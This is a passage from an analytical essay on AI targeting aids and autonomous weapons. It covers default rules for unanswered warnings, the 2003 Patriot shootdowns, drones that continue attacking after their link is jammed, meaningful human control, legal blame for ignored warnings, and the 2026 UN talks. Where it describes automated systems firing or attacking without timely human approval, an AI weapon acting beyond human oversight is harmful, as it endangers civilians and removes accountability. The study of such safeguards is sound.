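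| Answered in time | Attack-by-default: mistaken strikes stopped | Attack-by-default: legitimate strikes lost | Hold-by-default: mistaken strikes stopped | Hold-by-default: legitimate strikes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 18% | 64% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 80% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When supervisors answer half the warnings in time, hold-by-default stops 80 percent of mistaken strikes instead of 30 percent, but it loses 60 percent of legitimate ones instead of 10 percent. Both shares rise by 50 percentage points because strikes with unanswered warnings no longer go ahead. In general, the increase is 1 − a, the share of warnings not answered in time. The bottom row describes a weapon out of contact, where no warning is answered and the default alone determines whether a strike goes ahead.

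The better default depends on what share of unanswered attacks are mistaken and how bad each kind of error is. If a mistaken strike is ten times as bad as losing a legitimate one, holding does less harm when more than about 9 percent (1 in 11) of those attacks are mistaken. In the worked example, 2 percent of all proposals are mistaken, but 15.5 percent of those with a warning are. This suggests a system that attacks by default but switches to holding when there is a warning.

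The next table applies that idea to the 1,000 proposals. In it, supervisors answer half of the proposals in time and approve every unflagged one they answer.

| Rule for silence, per 1,000 proposals | Mistaken strikes carried out | Legitimate strikes lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always attack | 14.6 | 9.8 | 156 |
| Always hold | 4.6 | 500 | 546 |
| Attack, but hold if there is a warning | 5.6 | 58.8 | 115 |

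Holding every strike does badly here because it loses hundreds that nobody had reason to doubt. The mixed rule prevents nearly as many mistaken strikes while losing far fewer of these. But each of its warnings blocks the attack until a person allows it to proceed, so the warnings are no longer purely advisory.

These figures apply only if people behave the same way under either default. If strikes are held whenever staff don't answer, staff will probably answer faster and approve more carelessly. If a rises to 0.9 and h falls to 0.3, hold-by-default stops only 37 percent of mistaken strikes. The totals also don't determine what is lawful, because the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt applies however the software treats silence.

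### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The system had classified the Tornado as one because of its flight path as it began its descent. The system's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. The crew also queried the aircraft's identification equipment, which should have replied automatically with a code.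 They got no answer and fired in self-defence.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the inquiry, but ARI gives less than ten seconds. If ARI is right, the crew simply had too little time. If the inquiry is right, other causes probably contributed too. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew lacked links with headquarters, not that the missile launched itself.

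If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A warning that the track matched a descending aircraft might have persuaded them to wait, though they believed a missile was about to hit them. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

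A warning in the cockpit might have been the most useful. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. The airmen could have followed procedures for flying without the equipment, but only if they knew it had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of failure and a check with a control authority after each take-off. Either would have alerted people well before the aircraft came near a battery, while they still had time to act.

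A Patriot missile hit the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, near Karbala on 2 April and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the first of two accounts, Central Command's summary. In it, one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre. The centre made the same mistake, and then so did a second battery. Each report made the other units more confident, and the centre ordered the batteries to launch two missiles.

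According to Hawley, after the loss of the Tornado commanders had put the launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look before anything fired, but had left the system in automatic mode. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, the tactical director at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the system needed no further command, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley says that radar interference had produced a false track, and that the missile found no ballistic missile there and homed in on the F/A-18.

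The accounts differ on what caused the false track and on whether anyone meant to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, does not settle the matter in its public summary, noting that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. If Hawley is right, the standby setting blocked firing, but a person could release that block without realising it. A separate command for authorising fire would have prevented this.

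The last chance to abort the missile came while it was in flight. According to Hawley, an Army board thought there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley called the board's judgment hindsight, and Central Command took no disciplinary action.

A more recent case supports his doubts about late aborts, because a person gave the warning in plain words and it still did not produce a decision in time. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on US Navy jets, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to the investigation quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

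### How many friendly aircraft a battery sees

The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating procedure in Iraq was "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare classification error was likely to happen. The batteries hit two friendly aircraft, which is about 1 for every 20,000 sorties but 18 percent of their 11 engagements.

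Under the rule for comparing defaults, holding fire would have done less harm only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a ballistic missile through. Eleven engagements are far too few for a reliable ratio, but they show why the better default is less obvious here than for a drone looking for trucks. A commander who feared chemical warheads, as the coalition did, could reasonably have preferred to fire.

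After the second shooting, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for every engagement. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have caused.

An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended operating the batteries manually. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control. Hawley agrees that crews need to be able to question the system, but he thinks human approval of each shot could fail if many missiles arrived at once. He would keep a highly automatic mode for that case and train crews much longer on when to trust it. The Army began teaching operators to check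 the system's classifications, but similar errors still occurred in later tests when events did not follow the script.

### Drones that carry on without a link

A missile battery has its crew beside it, but a drone far behind enemy lines depends on a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. ARI calls jamming the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a drone that needs instructions becomes useless when the link fails. It adds that errors are also most dangerous then, because people cannot recall the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun mention slow links as another reason for building autonomous weapons.

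When the link fails determines how much a person has already decided. Suppose an operator confirms a particular truck as a launcher at 14:10 and the link fails at 14:11, just before impact. If the drone completes the attack, it is acting on a human decision about that truck. It resembles a homing missile, which also needs no further instructions after launch. The operator can no longer respond if someone walks up to the truck, but little time remains before impact.

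If the link fails at 14:06, before the drone has found anything, the operator has approved only a description of the target. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes target-recognition systems under development for which operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may attack them. Blanchard and Bruun similarly write that, with autonomous weapons in general, a person decides on types of target in advance and the weapon applies that decision to whatever it encounters. The person therefore has to judge before launch what the weapon is likely to do in that place, and some uncertainty always remains.

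The drone also needs instructions for what to do if it loses its link. It could return, circle until contact resumes, crash in an empty field or continue. An enemy with a jammer can stop every attack if the drone always aborts, but if it always continues, jamming removes the human veto and leaves the weapon armed. Commanders could avoid both problems by letting the drone finish an attack on a target that a person has already confirmed, but not start one on a target that nobody has seen.

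Human control until the last second is not always safer. Kahn points out that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable than they are. But engineers have tested that narrow task many times under similar conditions, and finding a launcher on unfamiliar farmland is much harder to test. According to ARI, Maven's image software, trained on Middle Eastern footage, was of little use for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine until developers added local images. A supervisor watching the screen might notice such a failure, but not if the weapon is out of contact.

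### Warning the commander before launch

When a warning cannot reach anyone during flight, the command can arrange for it to be given earlier, at the last moment when someone can still act on it. Before the drone takes off, the software could warn the commander that tractors with long trailers cross the area every afternoon, that the link usually fails beyond the river, or that a market closes at 14:30. Arkin's pre-mission advisor also came at this stage, but it presented rules and past cases, while this warning would describe what the weapon may encounter.

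The commander has more options than a supervisor with 10 seconds to decide, such as shrinking the area, waiting until the market has closed or choosing a weapon that keeps its communications link. But the warning is a forecast, so it may show that people often cross a field in the afternoon but not that nine of them will be beside the truck at 14:12. It also goes out of date if the launch slips by an hour, so the software should repeat the check just before take-off. The warning is advice as long as the commander can read it and launch anyway. It becomes a block if the launch control stays locked until the commander changes the plan or a superior signs.

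Limits on area, time and target type reduce what can go wrong after the link fails. In a hypothetical example, three harmless trucks an hour enter the drone's search area, and the software mistakes one in ten of them for a launcher. A drone that searches for 20 minutes will meet one truck on average, which gives about a 10 percent chance of a mistaken attack. A 5-minute search reduces that to about 2.5 percent. If traffic is evenly spread, halving the area roughly halves the risk. Both limits also make the drone less likely to find a real launcher, so a command can't tighten them indefinitely.

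A limit on target type is less dependable, because it works only as well as the recognition software. A limit of "rocket launchers only" did not protect the truck in the example, because the software had already labelled it a launcher. The drone can check its position and the time much more easily, although jamming may also affect navigation. A message suggesting a smaller area is advice, but the boundary becomes a block once the commander has set it and the software prevents attacks outside it.

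Another safeguard is to have the weapon request approval again if something has changed since the first approval. In *Human Factors Considerations in Autonomous Lethal Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Kiernan proposes that an armed drone alert its operator when it faces a moral choice and explain its reasoning, but the software would have to recognise a moral choice. A simpler trigger would be a measurable change, such as more people within 50 metres of the truck, or an approval more than five minutes old. The thresholds have to be high enough to avoid alert fatigue.

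A renewed request to the operator is a warning if the drone continues the attack unless the operator vetoes it, and a block if the drone waits for an answer. Without a communications link, the operator cannot answer, so a drone that waits will not attack, and the request makes no difference to a drone that continues.

An automatic abort removes the need for an answer. The software cancels the attack when it detects a condition that the commander chose before launch, such as people on foot near the target. In the 10-second example, it could begin turning the drone away while the supervisor was still reading the warning. But it can cancel legitimate attacks by mistake, and the enemy may learn to keep people near its launchers to trigger an abort. The drone also needs somewhere safe to go after an abort, because it is still armed and may come down on a house.

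An automatic abort stops the attack without having to persuade anybody, so it is more than advice. An authorised officer could override it while the link works, as with any other block, but nobody can once the link fails. It then works like the weapon that Galliott and Scholz designed to abandon an ordered strike. A commander who wants the attack to go ahead with people nearby therefore has to switch the abort off before take-off, without knowing who those people will be.

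## Whether a warned human is in control and responsible

A commander who switches off an automatic abort before take-off has made a human decision, but many people would deny that this amounts to control over the attack that follows. The same doubt applies to an officer who gets a warning but has no time to check it.

### Where the demand for human control came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, mainly through Article 36, a small British organisation. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the idea in a briefing paper for the group, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They started from the claims that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation,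 is not exercising control either. The second claim fits a passive user of decision-support software at least as well as it fits the supervisor of an autonomous weapon, although diplomats have mostly applied the phrase to weapons.

Governments never agreed on the word "meaningful". US policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves more room for a commander to make that judgment long before the attack.

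### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to give the phrase a precise content in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own, even if they could not have acted otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from a single mind to a whole system of people, machines and organisations, and set two conditions:

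- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

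On this account, a veto button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A homing missile that nobody can recall may meet both conditions if the person who fired it had identified the target and knew how the missile would behave. A weapon may fail both conditions even if its supervisor has 10 seconds to veto an attack.

In the truck case, the relevant reasons are to spare the patients in the clinic and to stop a launcher that may fire on a town. One can test whether the system tracks these reasons by changing the facts and checking whether the outcome changes. If staff have only the outdated no-strike list, they attack whether the ground floor holds a clinic or a carpet shop, so the system does not track the reason to spare patients.

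A warning helps the system treat a clinic differently from a carpet shop, though not reliably. In the worked example, the detector catches 90 percent of mistaken strikes, and if reviewers heed 60 percent of those warnings, they call off 54 percent of all mistaken strikes. They also call off 2 percent of legitimate strikes, because the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of them and reviewers heed 20 percent of those warnings.

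However, this difference need not come from the human. Suppose the reviewer tosses a coin for every flagged strike. The command then calls off 45 percent of mistaken strikes and 5 percent of legitimate ones, so the system still tracks the clinic, but only because of the software. If the software blocked every flagged strike and nobody could override it, the gap would be wider, at 90 and 10 percent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept this, since they don't require the operator's own mind to do the tracking. But tracking alone then cannot show that the warned person is in control.

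Tracing is the harder condition for a warned reviewer to satisfy. The reviewer who reads the warning at 14:20 probably knows that others will hold him or her answerable, but tracing also requires understanding the system. The reviewer must know that only about one warning in six is correct, and that the absence of a warning means little if the software uses the same outdated list. The approving officer has a different problem if the dismissed warning is missing from the file, because he or she may not know it was given.

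| Version of the truck case | Does the outcome respond to the clinic? | Who can best answer for the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, because the software uses the outdated list | No | Those who maintain the list or chose to rely on it |
| The reviewer reads the warning, checks the image and cancels | Yes | The reviewer |
| The reviewer checks the image, sees the ambulances and approves anyway | No, although the reviewer had the reason | The reviewer |
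| The reviewer dismisses the warning unread, after dozens of false ones | No | The reviewer in part, and the commander who accepted so many false warnings |
| The reviewer dismisses it, and the officer who approves never sees it | No | The reviewer, and whoever left warnings out of the file |
| The warning reaches a supervisor who needs 11 seconds and has 10 | No | Whoever set the veto window |

The warning ensures the right outcome in only one of these versions. In three others, it helps identify a person who had a reason to stop and did not. In the last, it changes nothing, and a command that blamed the supervisor would be blaming someone who made the right decision.

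The account sets no threshold, so it cannot be used to decide whether calling off 54 percent of mistaken strikes is enough. Tracing can also be too easy to satisfy, because a large programme will usually include an engineer who understood the software, but who may have left the company years ago. A more useful test is whether someone who understood the risk also had the power to reduce it at the time.

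### Whether forces may have to use warning systems

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected, but it doesn't specify any technology. A committee later reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal. Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000) states that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify them, though commanders have some discretion over which resources to use.

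On that reading, a command needs a good reason to leave a working warning system switched off. Lawyers have debated a similar question about precision-guided weapons. A common view is that armed forces do not have to buy them or use them in every attack, but that a commander who has one available may have to use it if it would spare civilians at a reasonable cost. The equivalent duty for warnings would apply to forces that already own a warning system.

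Reviewing the warnings may take only a modest amount of staff time. In the worked example, 1,000 proposals produce 116 warnings, and spending 15 minutes on each takes 29 hours. Reviewers who heed 60 percent of the correct warnings prevent about 11 mistaken strikes, so each prevented strike takes less than three hours of work. A crew under rocket fire could argue that this review is infeasible, but a staff planning several days ahead could hardly do so.

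Two objections to a duty remain. First, no public evidence shows how accurate any such system is in operations, and a poor detector could draw reviewers away from the files that need their attention. A duty should therefore apply only to systems that a force has tested on realistic cases. Second, a duty may backfire. If a dismissed warning can become evidence in court, a command can reduce its legal exposure by not installing the software. A commander who rejects a proven safeguard to avoid leaving records has not done everything feasible, but a prosecutor would find that much harder to prove than the dismissal of a logged alert.

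### Ignoring a warning as evidence of guilt

A state can breach the duty to verify a target without anyone having a guilty mind, but a war crime requires one, and courts have set different standards for it. In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. It defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events.

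A reviewer who receives a warning that is right 15.5 percent of the time does not know from it that the building is a clinic, so ignoring the warning would rarely be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court. But the reviewer does know there is a nearly one-in-six risk that it is a clinic, and proceeding without a two-minute check could plausibly count as reckless. If the reviewer opened the image and saw the ambulances, the case for knowledge is much stronger, and the log matters mainly as proof of when they looked.

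A log can prove that a warning appeared, but not that anyone read it. The defence would point out that 98 of the 116 warnings were false and that any overloaded person learns to dismiss such warnings. The prosecution could reply that nobody may take a one-in-six chance of bombing patients to save two minutes. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court would have to ask how much time the reviewer really had.

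An unread warning may also count against an attacker when a court examines proportionality. The Galić judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected. A warning on the screen is available information even if the officer didn't read it.

In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. A minute before firing, the crew gave the target's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that the location was on the no-strike list. US Central Command reported in 2016 that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not classify their failures as war crimes because they had not known that they were attacking a medical facility. Software could have checked the coordinates against the list in less than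 a second and issued a warning. Anyone who dismissed that warning would have found it much harder to claim ignorance.

### Silence as an excuse

An attacker may also argue that the software gave no warning. The closest precedent is NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three Chinese citizens. US planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had its location wrong, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor* concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to pursue senior leaders because another agency had given them false information. The United States later paid compensation to the victims and to China.

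The lack of a warning from a database can therefore protect individuals from criminal liability while their state still has to answer for the attack. That protection should depend on whether it was reasonable to rely on the database. In the worked example, only about 1 unflagged proposal in 440 is mistaken, so an officer who knows that the software has passed realistic tests may give some weight to the lack of a warning, as with any other sensor. But if the officer knows that the software never checks the age of an image, they cannot claim that the lack of a warning confirmed the image was recent. In the Minab case, if staff did expect Maven to flag old intelligence, as anonymous officials claim, an investigator should find out who told them it would.

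Blanchard and Bruun treat this as an open legal question. They note that both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems raise doubts about how far users may rely on a machine to meet their legal obligations.

Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), arguing that the law of armed conflict presupposes a rational, unbiased person in control of a technical tool, and that no such person exists. Software influences what its users notice, and developers build their own assumptions into it. In her example, a system that identifies threats by the way people walk may misidentify a civilian who uses an assistive device, and nobody notices if the reviewer shares the assumption behind the error. Greipl accepts that giving people time and requiring them to engage critically may help, but thinks these safeguards are unlikely to be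 enough.

This criticism applies to warnings too. Software that has learned to recognize only a narrow range of civilian movement will not warn that a person with an unusual gait might be a civilian. But if Greipl is right that control is spread over a system's whole life, developers could exercise some of it by including disabled people in the test cases before anyone uses the software. Her argument is therefore a stronger case for testing than against warnings.

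### Who takes the blame

Warnings may direct blame towards the person with the least power. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and society, calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes accidents in which the nearest human operator took the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A junior analyst who dismissed one warning among hundreds would fit the description. A commander who demanded 500 strikes a day and a supplier whose detector raised too many false alarms could both blame the analyst for dismissing the warning.

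This possibility gives institutions a bad incentive when they choose the cut-off. The loose setting in the earlier example floods reviewers with false warnings, but it attaches a warning to 98 percent of mistaken strikes. A supplier that mainly wants proof that it warned the customer would choose this setting.

Fear of blame can also change what reviewers do. A log makes a wrongly dismissed warning easy to find, but hardly anyone will trace a later rocket attack back to the reviewer who called off a legitimate strike. Reviewers who want to protect themselves will therefore cancel almost everything the software flags, so that an advisory warning works in practice like a block. If this raises h from 0.6 to 0.9 but also raises r from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected cost per flagged strike in the cost model rises from 0.79 to about 0.83, nearly as high as for a block that nobody can override.

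Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* proposes that the Pentagon name a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. It also calls for operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and for the software to keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning. The proposal would make it harder for everyone to claim that someone else was responsible. But naming the analyst would only formalise the crumple zone, in which a person with little control takes the blame. The named person should be senior enough to reduce the number of strikes or reject the software, because those powers determine whether careful review is possible.

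People may also hide behind a warning system by treating the absence of a warning as moral permission. This danger can develop slowly. Like Ringquist and Thompson, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that people may lose moral skill when technology removes the occasions for practising it. Warnings pose a particular risk because people no longer have to notice problems themselves. An officer who has relied on alerts for years may still judge well once the software points out a clinic, but may no longer look for one. Nobody has measured this effect in targeting staff, and the opposite could happen if each warning teaches reviewers what to look for.

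The case for warnings is that they present the person deciding with a reason while it can still change the decision. An officer who approves the strike on the truck without a warning has not considered the clinic at all. A warning requires the officer to accept or reject a specific reason, a choice he or she can later explain.

Warnings also leave a record, which can protect a junior analyst as well as incriminate one. A log of 80 warnings in an hour, for example, would be evidence of an impossible workload. But the record can protect the analyst only if it reaches someone outside the chain of command. Institutions can easily keep records to themselves, as the Pentagon did when it withheld its Minab report.

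One person's blame does not reduce another's, so an analyst's carelessness does not lessen the responsibility of a commander who made careful work impossible. The strongest objection to warnings, that they shift blame from commanders to analysts, applies to inquiries that examine only what the analyst did, rather than to the warnings themselves.

### The US directive and the Political Declaration

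The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets the US standard on human judgment, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It has rules on testing, training and interfaces that operators can readily understand. The January 2023 text was due for an update by early September 2026.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They blame this gap on a mistaken belief that such software preserves human judgement because it does not itself apply force. The directive does cover some of this software when it is part of a weapon, because its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes functions that point out potential targets to the operator. Target-recognition software inside a weapon is therefore subject to the rules while the same software on a headquarters computer is not,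 although the risk to the people in the clinic is much the same.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has a wider scope. The United States launched it in February 2023 and published a revised text that November, which dozens of countries have endorsed. It explicitly treats decision-support systems as military AI. Endorsing states agree, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and to train users well enough to make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding, and a state can satisfy much of it by providing training.

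### The UN negotiations on autonomous weapons

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The group's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure compliance with international law. Its recommended measures include limits on target types, duration and area, a human assessment of legal obligations, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. It also says that states and individuals cannot transfer responsibility to machines.

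A separate clause in the draft recommended that states prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". It did not specify how, though other clauses recommended training, guidance and understandable interfaces. A government could have complied with a warning label, a forced delay or a lecture. The clause was in a list of things that states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete that phrase, which set the list apart from legal duties. Its March statement to the expert group, *Box IV* (2026), also called for states to negotiate the draft into a legally binding instrument.

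| Text | Does it cover decision-support systems? | Role of people | Automation bias | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only functions that are part of a weapon | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | General rules on training and interfaces | Binding within the Pentagon |
| Political Declaration (November 2023) | Yes | Senior oversight and trained users | Training to mitigate it | None |
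| UN expert group's draft (December 2025) | No | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | States should prevent and mitigate it | None |

The expert group revised this text several times in 2026. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation, particularly its detailed measures on human control in paragraph 36. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. An earlier version of the text had included such a restriction, but the drafters removed it. Without the restriction, a weapon's target list could include a civilian bus that soldiers use for one day, and the weapon would attack civilians if the bus were still on the list the next morning.

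The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, with paragraph 36 now referring to "control and human judgment" instead of human judgement and control. Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. The December formula had already omitted the word "meaningful". An event during the same week's session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

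The chair also explained that the report's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. This suggests that a missile battery with an automatic mode would count even while its crew was operating it manually. A weapon may fall outside the description if personnel have picked out the particular group of targets, such as one enemy formation, but not if they have only defined a category from which the weapon chooses. An operator who confirms one truck is therefore in a different position from one who approves "launchers in this valley".

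States disagreed about the value of the result. In a session included in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair called it monumental. Austria replied that the outcome was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text.

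The chair's presentation mentions risk-mitigation measures in general terms and does not name automation bias, so the December clause is evidence of what the group considered but not of what states finally agreed.

The treaty's review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. States gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Seven countries had proposed treaty negotiations, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this,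 according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Any one of the three could block such rules under the consensus rule.

### Whether decision-support systems need their own rules

The new mandate concerns autonomous weapons, so even a binding treaty in 2028 might not apply to the software that most often gives a human reviewer a reason to attack. If a treaty adopted the December wording on automation bias, it would protect the judgement of someone supervising an autonomous weapon but not that of someone approving 50 software-generated targets an hour.

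That is the best argument for separate rules. Dorsey and Bo add that people often describe decision-support systems as mere aids, though in practice they may limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the United States extend Directive 3000.09 and require a legal review of decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare". They also propose standards for buying such software, more funding for testing, and training for commanders in how it can fail.

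Opponents can reply that existing law already applies to the person who orders the attack, whatever software he or she used. Decision support is also a very broad category, which includes a program that nominates people for attack, a map of water mains and a warning about an ambulance. Rules written for the first could burden the other two and discourage armed forces from adopting safeguards. Opponents can also object that adding decision support to the Geneva talks would give states another subject on which to withhold consensus.

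Blanchard and Bruun set out three options: include decision-support systems in existing efforts on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed and build on what they have learned about human oversight of autonomous weapons.

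The objection about breadth is a good argument against one set of rules for all decision-support software, but not against rules for particular functions. Software that nominates targets could face strict testing and legal review. A warning system needs lighter rules, such as requirements that users be told what it does not check and that each warning be kept in the strike file. National forces could adopt these rules without waiting for an agreement in Geneva. Verification is harder, since an outside government can check a missile's range or warhead more easily than it can find out whether an officer read a message before approving a strike.
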